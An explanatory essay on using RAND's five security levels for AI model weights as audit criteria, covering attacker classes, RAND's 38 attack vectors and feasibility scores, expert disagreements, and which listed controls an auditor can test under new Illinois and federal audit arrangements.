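# RAND's Security Levels for AI Model Weights as a Yardstick for Auditing Developers' Claims

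## What RAND's five levels are and what an audit needs

Model weights are the numbers that encode an AI model's capabilities. Developers produce them by training the model on very large datasets, and the largest models' weights are stored in files totaling terabytes. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring, filters or terms of use.

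The files are worth stealing because they cost so much more to make than to use. RAND (2024), a nonprofit policy research organisation in California, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a large model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights needs only that computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

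Weights are also easier to guard than most other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often come from public sources. Weights are terabytes of numbers, which are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

### A shared language for developers and policymakers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting these files. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at a company called Pattern Labs. The levels were meant to give AI developers and policymakers a "shared language", so that both could discuss threats, defences and results using the same technical definitions.

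By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a voluntary policy that matched a model's dangerous capabilities to safety requirements. According to RAND, such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from but had no concrete plans for the security measures. General cybersecurity frameworks did not help much, because they had moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. Two companies could follow the same framework and reach "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. RAND thought this was reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when the public shares the loss.

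The main evidence came from interviews. The report's conclusion mentions 31 experts and its methodology chapter 32; the breakdown in the methodology chapter adds up to 32:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models)
- 6 other senior staff at such companies
- 6 government national security personnel who specialise in information security
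- 6 information security experts from industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at the kind of company whose security the levels describe. They know the systems best but also have an interest in what counts as adequate security. RAND cautions that any given recommendation in the report may not have had every expert's support.

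### Five classes of attacker

Each security level corresponds to a class of attacking operation, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on protecting AI techniques and know-how, reprint the five definitions from 2024. Each one describes operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the following:

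| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
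| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; the insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
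| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

The titles are only illustrations. Where a title and a definition conflict, RAND says the definition takes precedence. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation has everything that an OC3 operation has, including the possibility of an insider.

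The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

The figures in the budget column cover spending on the specific operation and leave out tools that the attacker already owns. RAND gives the example of someone who prices an attack at $500,000 because that is what it costs to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. But a state that already has such a tool pays far less to use it again. A developer therefore cannot show that it is safe from OC4 by estimating that a break-in would cost an outsider $11 million.

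OC3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because RAND judges that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, so a company could stop one group and remain open to the other. The SL2 threat model, which covers only the classes below OC3, does not include insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

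### Five levels of protection

A system reaches a level if it can hold off the matching class of operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also reprint these definitions. The table here gives the verb phrase its own column because the strength of the claim varies by level.

| Level | Strength of the claim | Operations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
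| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professionals (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | Standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
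| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | Top-priority operations by the strongest institutions (OC5) | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The word "most" first appears at SL2, is absent at SL3 and appears again at SL4, though its absence at SL3 probably matters little. The change at SL5 matters more. The first four definitions describe what a system can do, while the fifth describes what somebody could plausibly claim about it. A system could satisfy the SL5 wording if informed people found the claim credible, even if nobody had shown that it would stop such an operation. The same chapter of the 2024 report also describes SL5 more briefly as a system "protected from" top-priority operations, and anyone who quotes that description makes a much stronger claim than the definition supports.

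Nevo and colleagues give percentage bands for the chance that an attacker can carry out a particular kind of attack, but they attach no numbers to "likely" and "most" in the definitions of the levels. This matters because attackers can try again. A system that stops 90% of OC4 operations stops most of them, but if ten such operations target it and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

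In 2024, RAND said that no one could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The levels also cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, across training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation at another organisation's site. They leave out tampering with a model, outages and the misuse of legitimate access. A developer at SL4 could still have a model that helps customers do harm. Since 2026, "SL4" on its own has been ambiguous, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel set of levels for techniques and know-how. They call the original scale WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) and the new one ISL1 to ISL5 (for insights), and they describe a company that might reasonably aim for both WSL4 and ISL2.

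### What RAND says the levels are for

RAND published a benchmark for each level, listing the controls (individual security measures, such as encrypting stored weights) that its experts estimated to be the minimum for that level. They assigned controls to levels partly by considering which attackers could feasibly carry out the attack each control addresses. The level is the result to be achieved, and the benchmark is a set of measures for achieving it. RAND attaches disclaimers to both.

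Nevo and colleagues write that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard" and offer them as suggested steps for companies improving their security. RAND says the benchmarks represent "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. The 2026 follow-up repeats the point for its own lists.

RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to judge which real systems meet the requirements, since systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing. It also warns that prescriptive lists can distract an organisation from its own weak points. Yet it made its benchmarks more prescriptive than flexible, because flexible frameworks can leave people with insecure systems even when they follow them faithfully.

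RAND does endorse one use that resembles auditing. A benchmark can help identify whether an organisation's security "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a level or reaches similar goals in a slightly different way. This gives stronger evidence against a company's claim than for it. If a company claims SL3 but lacks a large share of the SL3 controls and has nothing equivalent in their place, an outsider has good grounds to doubt the claim. Having every control on the list shows only that the company meets an estimated minimum, which is weaker evidence than showing that a crime syndicate would fail to steal the weights.

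The report is not entirely consistent here. In its conclusion, RAND goes further and writes that organisations can use the whole framework to assess "whether they roughly meet the threshold" of a level. This lets an organisation conclude that it roughly meets a level, though RAND has in mind organisations assessing themselves. Readers understandably went from there to using the levels as a grade.

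### What an audit consists of

An audit compares evidence with a stated requirement, called the audit criterion, and reports the result as a finding. The evidence can include configuration settings, access logs, interviews and the auditor's own attempts to get past a control. In practice, most findings describe a gap between the evidence and the criterion. Without a criterion that the auditor and the developer can interpret in the same way, a finding is only the auditor's opinion.

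Auditors test a control's design separately from its operation over time. For example, multiparty authorisation, which is on RAND's SL3 list, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions involving the weights. To test the design, an auditor asks whether the rule would stop a lone employee if everyone followed it, who counts as a second approver, and whether an administrator can switch the rule off. To test the operation, the auditor samples access records from a period such as the past six months and checks that a second person approved each request. A well-designed control can still fail in use. For instance, engineers might start sharing an approver's password during an outage and continue afterwards, which an inspection on a single day would probably miss.

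Auditors also state how much confidence readers should place in their conclusion, using terms from accountancy. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has done enough testing to state a positive conclusion, such as that the controls met the criterion in all important respects, with high but not absolute confidence. Limited assurance takes less work, mainly enquiries and analysis, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the controls fell short. This statement sounds reassuring, and readers often mistake it for reasonable assurance.

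An auditor using RAND's scale must choose whether to check that the developer has the controls listed in a level's benchmark or that the system would likely thwart the attacker named in the level's definition. Ordinary audit methods work for many of the listed controls. The definition is much harder to audit against, because six months of orderly access records cannot show that an intelligence agency with 100 people and $10 million would fail to steal the weights.

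### Who now asks for outside audits

The question has become practical because Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither required independent audits at that point. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

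Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the act's main audit terms. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. In their reports, they must evaluate the developer's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the act. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends both to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

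These audits largely test developers against their own criteria. The act requires companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the auditor confirms that they comply "with their own standards". Neither summary describes an outside security scale as the criterion. A RAND level could still enter an Illinois audit if the developer had written one into its framework, and the auditor would then have to decide what the developer meant by it.

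At the federal level there is only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

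Auditors would call that a test of operation, with the company's own intention as the criterion. A company that set out to stop only amateurs, and did so, would pass. The passages that The Western Journal quotes don't specify a security level, RAND's or anyone else's. The controls they describe mostly concern what a model does, such as hacking into other systems, and the passages don't mention theft of its weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not settle on a common auditor or testing method, but agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

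## How RAND turned attackers into lists of controls

An auditor who finds a control missing needs to know what it was meant to stop, and that depends on how RAND built its lists. RAND defined the five classes of attacker, listed the ways of getting at a set of weights, estimated how well each class could carry out each of them, and then sorted security measures into levels. It started the sorting with a simple rule, then adjusted the results over several rounds of expert comment.

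### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee. Nevo and colleagues gathered candidates from published work and from the experts they interviewed, then searched for real cases. A vector made the final list if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. A few techniques that only some states use qualified under the last criterion. For those, outsiders have only the experts' word and perhaps a similar public case.

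RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. It left out attacks unlikely to be part of a theft, such as poisoning a model's training data. The table below shows all 38, each with the level at which controls against it should first appear. These levels come from applying RAND's sorting rule, explained further down, to its published scores. RAND did not publish the levels itself.

| Category | Attack vectors and the level the rule gives |
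|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws that have a patch (SL1); reported flaws without a full patch (SL1); individual zero-days (SL2); zero-days at scale (SL3) |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering (SL1); guessing or cracking passwords (SL1); exposed credentials (SL1); expanding illegitimate access (SL1) |
| Undermining the access control system | Encryption or authentication flaws (SL3); intentional backdoors (SL4); code flaws (SL3); secret material that undermines a protocol (SL3) |
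| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong configuration (SL1); extra, less secure copies (SL1); alternative, less secure ways to log in (SL3) |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine learning software and hardware (SL2); compromise of the machine learning supply chain (SL2); prompts that trigger code (SL1); model extraction (SL4); model distillation (SL3) |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks (SL3); side-channel attacks (SL4); eavesdropping and wiretaps (SL3) |
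| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems (SL3); planted portable devices (SL1); access to devices elsewhere (SL3); evading physical access controls (SL4); defeating hardware protection (SL4); armed break-in (SL4); military takeover (SL5) |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment (SL2); outside code in the codebase (SL2); vendors with access to information (SL3) |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation (SL3); extortion (SL3); candidate placement (SL4); leverage over the organisation (SL4); access that the organisation's leaders approve (SL3) |

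A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the vendor and the defenders don't know about. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet. In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's weights from its answers to many queries. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train an imitation of the model.

### What a feasibility score means

RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 by how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5.

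Each of these percentages applies to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is higher when many try.

RAND scored attacks against an average technology company with roughly the SL1 controls. If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the target has that defence. An auditor therefore can't use the scores to estimate how well an attack would work against a developer that has the SL3 or SL4 controls.

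An attack counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count, but gaining a real foothold does, even if stealing the weights would take several more attacks. An SL1 system can supposedly "likely thwart" amateurs, yet amateurs score 3, a 40–60% chance of success, against an SL1 company on three vectors: unpatched software, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and exposed credentials. Both can be true because an attacker with that chance of taking one step can have a much smaller chance of stealing the weights, which the scores don't measure.

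The scores also combine ability with willingness. RAND asked how likely it was that the weakness existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk. A military takeover of the facility scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5 because RAND expects the cost to be enormous and retaliation likely, not because it thinks states would find a takeover hard. A state that wanted a model badly enough might attack anyway, and the score would then be too low even with no change in anyone's skills or defences.

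RAND is inconsistent about which attacker in a class the scores describe. The note under its table refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class, but the accompanying explanation says the scores represent whichever member is most capable of the attack in question. The explanation is probably right, because it contains the definitions RAND gave its experts.

### Whose opinion a score represents

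The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts discussed the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An expert's silence on a score could therefore mean agreement, lack of knowledge or lack of time.

Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average and instead describes each score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. It also threw out claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. This filter probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because a known attack shows that an attack is feasible, while a lack of known attacks doesn't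 show that it is infeasible.

The published table doesn't show the range of experts' estimates for each vector or how many experts commented on it. A score of 2 could come from three experts who all said 2, or from two who said 1 and one who said 4. An auditor who cites a score as evidence should treat it as informed opinion with an unknown spread.

### From scores to controls

RAND assigns a control against an attack vector to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. A score of 1 covers chances of success up to one in five, so RAND in effect treats attacks with those odds as infeasible.

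The rule places ten vectors at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. In 28 of the 38 cases, the score that decides the placement is exactly 2. A score one point lower would have moved the vector to a higher level or, in the case of military takeover, off the scale, so the boundaries between levels are much less firm than they look in the lists.

Social engineering shows how the process worked for an attack that criminals can easily carry out. It scores 3 for OC1, 4 for OC2 and 5 for the rest, so controls against it start at SL1. The SL1 benchmark requires multifactor authentication, usually a password plus a text message or an app. Slightly more advanced attacks get past these methods, and Nevo and colleagues cite a phishing service that can do this and reportedly costs $400 a month. At SL2, staff therefore need hardware security keys, which resist phishing, for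 sensitive interactions with the weights. The security team also sends its own phishing emails to find employees who need more training. SL3 relies less on people's behaviour. For example, software disables links in emails from outside. The rule determines only the level at which controls start, and RAND and its experts decided how much stronger the protection should become at each later level.

RAND derives controls against side-channel attacks in the same way, though it considers these attacks feasible only for states. They pick up information that equipment gives off unintentionally, for instance through its power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak terabytes of weights this way, but an encryption key is short and may unlock them. RAND rates the feasibility of these attacks at 1 for attackers up to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so controls start at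 SL4. The SL4 controls protect against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which exploit leaked emissions. For example, a machine that holds weights must not share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. SL5 adds stronger measures such as noise injection and time delays.

This second placement is shaky. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment, far below the OC3 budget of $1 million, to extract decryption keys from outside a room. It also names side-channel attacks as one of the two vectors on which opinions differed most. One more point for OC3 would have put the TEMPEST measures on the SL3 list.

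### How many vectors only states can use

RAND's summary says that "about a dozen" vectors are likely infeasible for nonstate actors but feasible for states. Its fifth chapter and its conclusion say eight. Neither figure quite matches the table, where nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3:

- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
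- defeating hardware protection
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement (training someone to get hired)
- leverage over the organisation, for example through an investment

All of these except military takeover score above 1 for OC4, which presumably explains the figure of eight. But the chapter describes its eight as feasible for "OC4 or OC5", which would make nine. The source of the dozen is less clear. If a score of 2 also counted as infeasible for OC3, the number of vectors beyond that class would rise from nine to nineteen. An auditor is safer naming the vectors than quoting either total.

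### Where judgement replaced the rule

Under the rule, SL5 adds only one new vector, military takeover. Yet the SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures to those of SL4, including a completely isolated network for storing weights and eight independent security layers. Most of the 17 strengthen the defence against vectors introduced at lower levels.

Some controls are also required at lower levels than their scores would put them. Direct physical access scores 1 for OC1 and OC2. Based on that score alone, guards would first be required at SL3, but SL2 already requires guarded data centres and a visitor log. The guards probably cost most developers nothing extra, because RAND counts that requirement as met if the weights are in a standard cloud provider's data centre.

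RAND also considered how controls interact and how many layers of defence a system needs in case some fail, and it looked for "reasonable compromises" when experts disagreed. It describes the process as general engagement with the experts' feedback "rather than a strict formulaic process", so another team with the same scores might arrive at different lists.

None of RAND's tables pairs the controls with the attack vectors they block. The detailed descriptions sometimes make the connection, as with social engineering. Where they don't, an auditor considering a compensating control (a different measure that achieves the same purpose) must first work out what the original control was for, and two competent auditors could reach different answers.

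### Why SL3 covers both gangs and insiders

The measures needed against criminal groups only partly overlap with those needed against insiders, so RAND included both sets in the SL3 benchmark.

Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. For example, an interface that lets researchers use the weights without copying them helps against both. Other SL3 controls mainly address one group. Screening people with access every six months is mainly meant to stop insiders, while installing critical updates on personal devices within two days is mainly meant to stop outside hackers.

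The list is demanding because it is a union. The OC3 scores describe the best-placed attacker for each vector, so together they describe an opponent with a syndicate's hacking skills and an insider's access, which few real attackers would have. A developer could fall short of the benchmark because it lacks a screening programme and still be well protected against gangs. An auditor who reports only "SL3 not met" hides that, and should also state which attacker the gap helps.

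### Where the experts disagreed

Experts' opinions varied little on the 15 vectors in the four categories of ordinary digital attack, but widely on the 18 that involve physical access, supply chains, human intelligence or unusual access to data and networks. For the five AI-specific vectors, most experts agreed that nobody could be very certain. Views on model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", but its published scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 don't show that range.

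The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes. Seven of the nine vectors that only states can use belong to the disputed categories. The experts therefore agreed least on the scores behind the SL4 and SL5 lists. RAND thinks the scores may well be too low, partly because many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

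The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks, so an auditor who finds a large gap at these levels can reasonably say that the developer falls short of what specialists expect. At SL3, some experts wanted the level slightly higher or lower and others wanted to add or remove a few measures, so one missing SL3 control is weak evidence against a developer.

At SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed about what security requires. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a developer with only the SL3 controls is already as safe as SL5 is meant to make it. A developer with every SL5 control is still exposed if the second group is right. An auditor can report which SL5 controls are in place, but the experts don't agree enough to support the conclusion that those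 controls would stop an OC5 operation.

Several specific requirements were also disputed:

- **How many people have access.** Some experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to something like the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. An auditor can count people against these limits, but a developer with 25 people who can make copies has missed a number that RAND chose amid disagreement.
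- **Limits on output rates.** Experts argued over whether capping how much data can leave a system with access to the weights is very useful or both ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.
- **Honeypots.** These are decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights, that raise an alarm when someone touches them. They are on the SL3 list even though Nevo and colleagues report that many experts believe they don't work.

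Experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented basic security infrastructure was valuable and that confidential computing was a strategic next step. Confidential computing protects data during processing by keeping them inside a secure area of the hardware. It was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

The experts agreed more on which controls belong in a benchmark than on which ones contribute most to security. RAND's lists therefore give an auditor no agreed basis for calling one missing control minor and another critical, or for treating 90% of the controls as 90% of the protection. An auditor who ranks the gaps in a partly completed list has to supply their own reasoning for the ranking.

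### Extending the method to know-how

In July 2026, RAND applied the same approach to AI techniques and know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposed five cumulative security levels matched to the same five classes of attacker. They consulted experts, conducted a targeted literature review and performed a gap analysis.

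The new levels for insights build on the ones for weights. To protect its insights, a developer must first reach a suitable level for the underlying models and then add further measures, partly because someone with the weights can learn some of the techniques behind them. An audit of a claim about insights must therefore also cover the weights.

Insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation. The main principle for protecting them is compartmentalisation, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people or devices hold a complete insight. The experts rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats to insights as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, whereas for weights, bribery and extortion had scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The controls needed against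 a class of attacker can therefore depend on what it is trying to steal, so an auditor can't apply a finding from one scale to the other.

RAND also presents the new levels more cautiously. The 2024 benchmarks leaned towards the prescriptive, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the 2026 framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They describe the security an organisation would probably need if it wanted, or was expected, to protect a certain insight from a certain class of attacker. They leave it to others to decide which insights deserve protection and whether the cost is worthwhile. An auditor therefore needs someone else to choose the target level first.

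## Which of the listed controls an auditor can test

Once someone has chosen a target level, the auditor has to decide whether the controls listed for it are precise enough to test. Accountants already have general rules for this. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance work on anything other than historical financial information, so auditors can apply it to security controls. Before accepting a job, they must establish that the criteria are suitable, which includes having five characteristics:

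- **Relevance:** the results help the report's intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness:** the results don't omit factors that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- **Neutrality:** the results are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can understand the results.

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria and that the report's users must be able to see the criteria. If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the auditor must decline the assurance engagement unless law or regulation requires it. If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the auditor can report on that part and may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest.

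### How RAND's lists measure up

RAND describes every control in full in Appendix B of its 2024 report. The lists help a reader judge whether a developer falls short of what specialists expect. They are incomplete, because RAND offers them as estimated minimums and left out some measures that lacked evidence but might prove useful.

Some controls raise a neutrality problem because they let the audited company help decide what they cover. At SL1, access controls must cover the weights, the codebase, the main data store and whatever else the security team designates as sensitive. At SL3, the security team certifies which ways of using the weights are hard to abuse. A company could make its audit easier by designating fewer things as sensitive or certifying more uses as hard to abuse.

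Most of the text is understandable, apart from a few errors that affect testing.

Reliability varies most from one control to the next. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) describes criteria as reliable if "similarly qualified practitioners" can apply them with reasonably consistent results. Two auditors with similar training should agree on how many people can copy a file, but they could easily disagree about whether a team of hired attackers is "elite".

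The IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process. RAND published its method but not the experts' individual comments, and it says the levels are not a standard. An auditor should therefore probably assess RAND's controls one by one rather than presume they are suitable.

### Numbers and plain facts

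The easiest controls to test are those that set a number or an outright ban. RAND's SL3, for example, caps the number of people with access at 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access. It also requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the data centre machines. An auditor can also check the SL2 rule that weights stay on servers and never on laptops.

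An auditor may have to interpret even a numerical requirement. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, so a developer with 3,000 employees needs a team of 150. The SL4 list specifies only "about 100 people or more". Since each level includes the controls from the levels below it, the developer still needs 150 people at SL4, but an auditor who read only the SL4 list would accept 100. The auditor must also decide whether contractors count.

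Many of RAND's numbers are only examples. SL3 requires developers to keep software "aggressively up to date", and RAND offers two days for critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems as an "e.g.". It also uses "e.g." for the hourly sweeps for intruders and the monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices, but not for the caps on the number of people.

A developer that updates its laptops within three days misses SL3's example deadline but could still argue that it updates aggressively. If the example deadlines aren't binding, SL3 differs little from SL2, which requires software to be "reasonably" up to date and gives example deadlines of 7 and 21 days. The auditor can avoid this argument by agreeing with the developer beforehand to use the example deadlines as the criterion, and saying so in the report.

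### Words such as "elite"

Other controls depend on vague adjectives. SL3 requires red-teaming, in which an "elite external team" with "substantial funding" attacks the system as an adversary would. At SL4, the security team must have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, and the company must spend a "nonnegligible" part of its annual budget on information security. Under the IAASB's rule on vague descriptions, none of these is a suitable criterion as it stands.

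RAND sometimes gives enough detail for a better test. It says that elite teams commonly include people from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which searches for zero-days, and have a proven record of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An auditor could ask for the team members' work histories and a list of vulnerabilities they have found. RAND doesn't require that background, so if a team lacks it, the auditor would have to explain why the team is or isn't good enough.

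The same control also sets requirements that an auditor can check against the contract and the red team's account. The red team must receive the system's design and code, employee credentials to imitate an insider, and any other access that would let it test a different part of the system.

An auditor can test the security team's "unreasonable" power fairly well. RAND says the SL4 security team has a veto "formally and in practice" over network, product and work environment decisions that could undermine security. The formal veto should appear in company policy. To test the veto in practice, the auditor can list the past year's decisions that the team objected to and check what happened. If management overrode 4 of 12 objections, the team doesn't have a veto in practice. If the team never objected, the result is ambiguous, because it may have had no reason to object or may have learned that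 objecting was pointless.

"Nonnegligible" is harder to test because RAND gives no figure, and a company could argue that either 1% or 10% of its budget qualifies. The auditor can report the percentage and let readers judge whether it is enough.

### Requirements from other standards

RAND takes some of its requirements from existing US standards:

- SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", which apply to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. It also includes CMMC Level 3, a set of defence contractor requirements that was unfinished in 2024.
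- SL4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, part of a federal security programme for cloud services.
- SL5 includes protection equivalent to that required for top secret, compartmented intelligence.
- SL1 to SL4 each require a further stage of a model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for "zero trust" networks, which don't trust a user or device merely for being inside the network. The stages are Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal.

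RAND calls for security measures from schemes such as FedRAMP, but it explicitly does not require FedRAMP certification at SL4 or government accreditation at SL5. An auditor therefore can't fail a developer for lacking either one, and must test the underlying requirements or rely on someone else's audit of them.

A certificate from an earlier outside audit can save an auditor work if it covers the systems that matter for protecting the weights. A certificate for the company's payroll system, for example, is no evidence that its weights are secure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to confirm that earlier outside audits covered the model training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

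Auditors also need to name the edition of SP 800-171 they used, because a later revision could add or remove requirements. RAND cites Revision 2, as updated in January 2021.

An auditor also can't test a requirement they can't read. For top secret systems, RAND points to some published specifications but says developers should consult government bodies for the full set. The IAASB allows criteria that only the intended users can see, so an audit for a government agency might work, but a public report would not.

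Some of the outside standards RAND uses cover less than they appear to. SL4 requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a specification for tracing how software was built. RAND notes that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies, the other packages it relies on. A developer could meet Level 3 for a program that depends on code nobody has checked, so RAND says the full dependency tree needs separate verification.

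### Controls that the experts doubt

An auditor can confirm that honeypots, the disputed decoys on the SL3 list, are in place and have someone open a fake weights file to see whether the alarm goes off. This shows whether the alarm works, but not whether a real thief would touch the decoy. Since RAND says most employees should not know about the honeypots, the auditor should involve as few people as possible and leave the locations out of the report.

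RAND considers the seven controls it lists under "AI model resilience" less reliable than most of its other measures, and it expects its recommendations on them to change quickly. These controls include adversarial training, in which the developer adds examples of known attacks to the training data, and small random changes to the model's outputs that make the weights harder to reconstruct.

Training records can show that a developer carried out adversarial training. But RAND doesn't say which known attacks the training should cover, so a developer that used two-year-old examples would arguably comply. The auditor should report controls like this separately, because including them in a total counts them equally with much better-established measures such as hardware security keys.

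### Controls that were not ready in 2024

SL4 requires confidential computing "when available", so the auditor has to establish what was available on the date of the audit. A product sold as confidential computing could still fall short of what RAND wants. The secure area of the hardware should resist physical attacks, which 2024's graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) did not do. It should also run only code audited and signed in advance, and that code must never output the weights or their encryption key.

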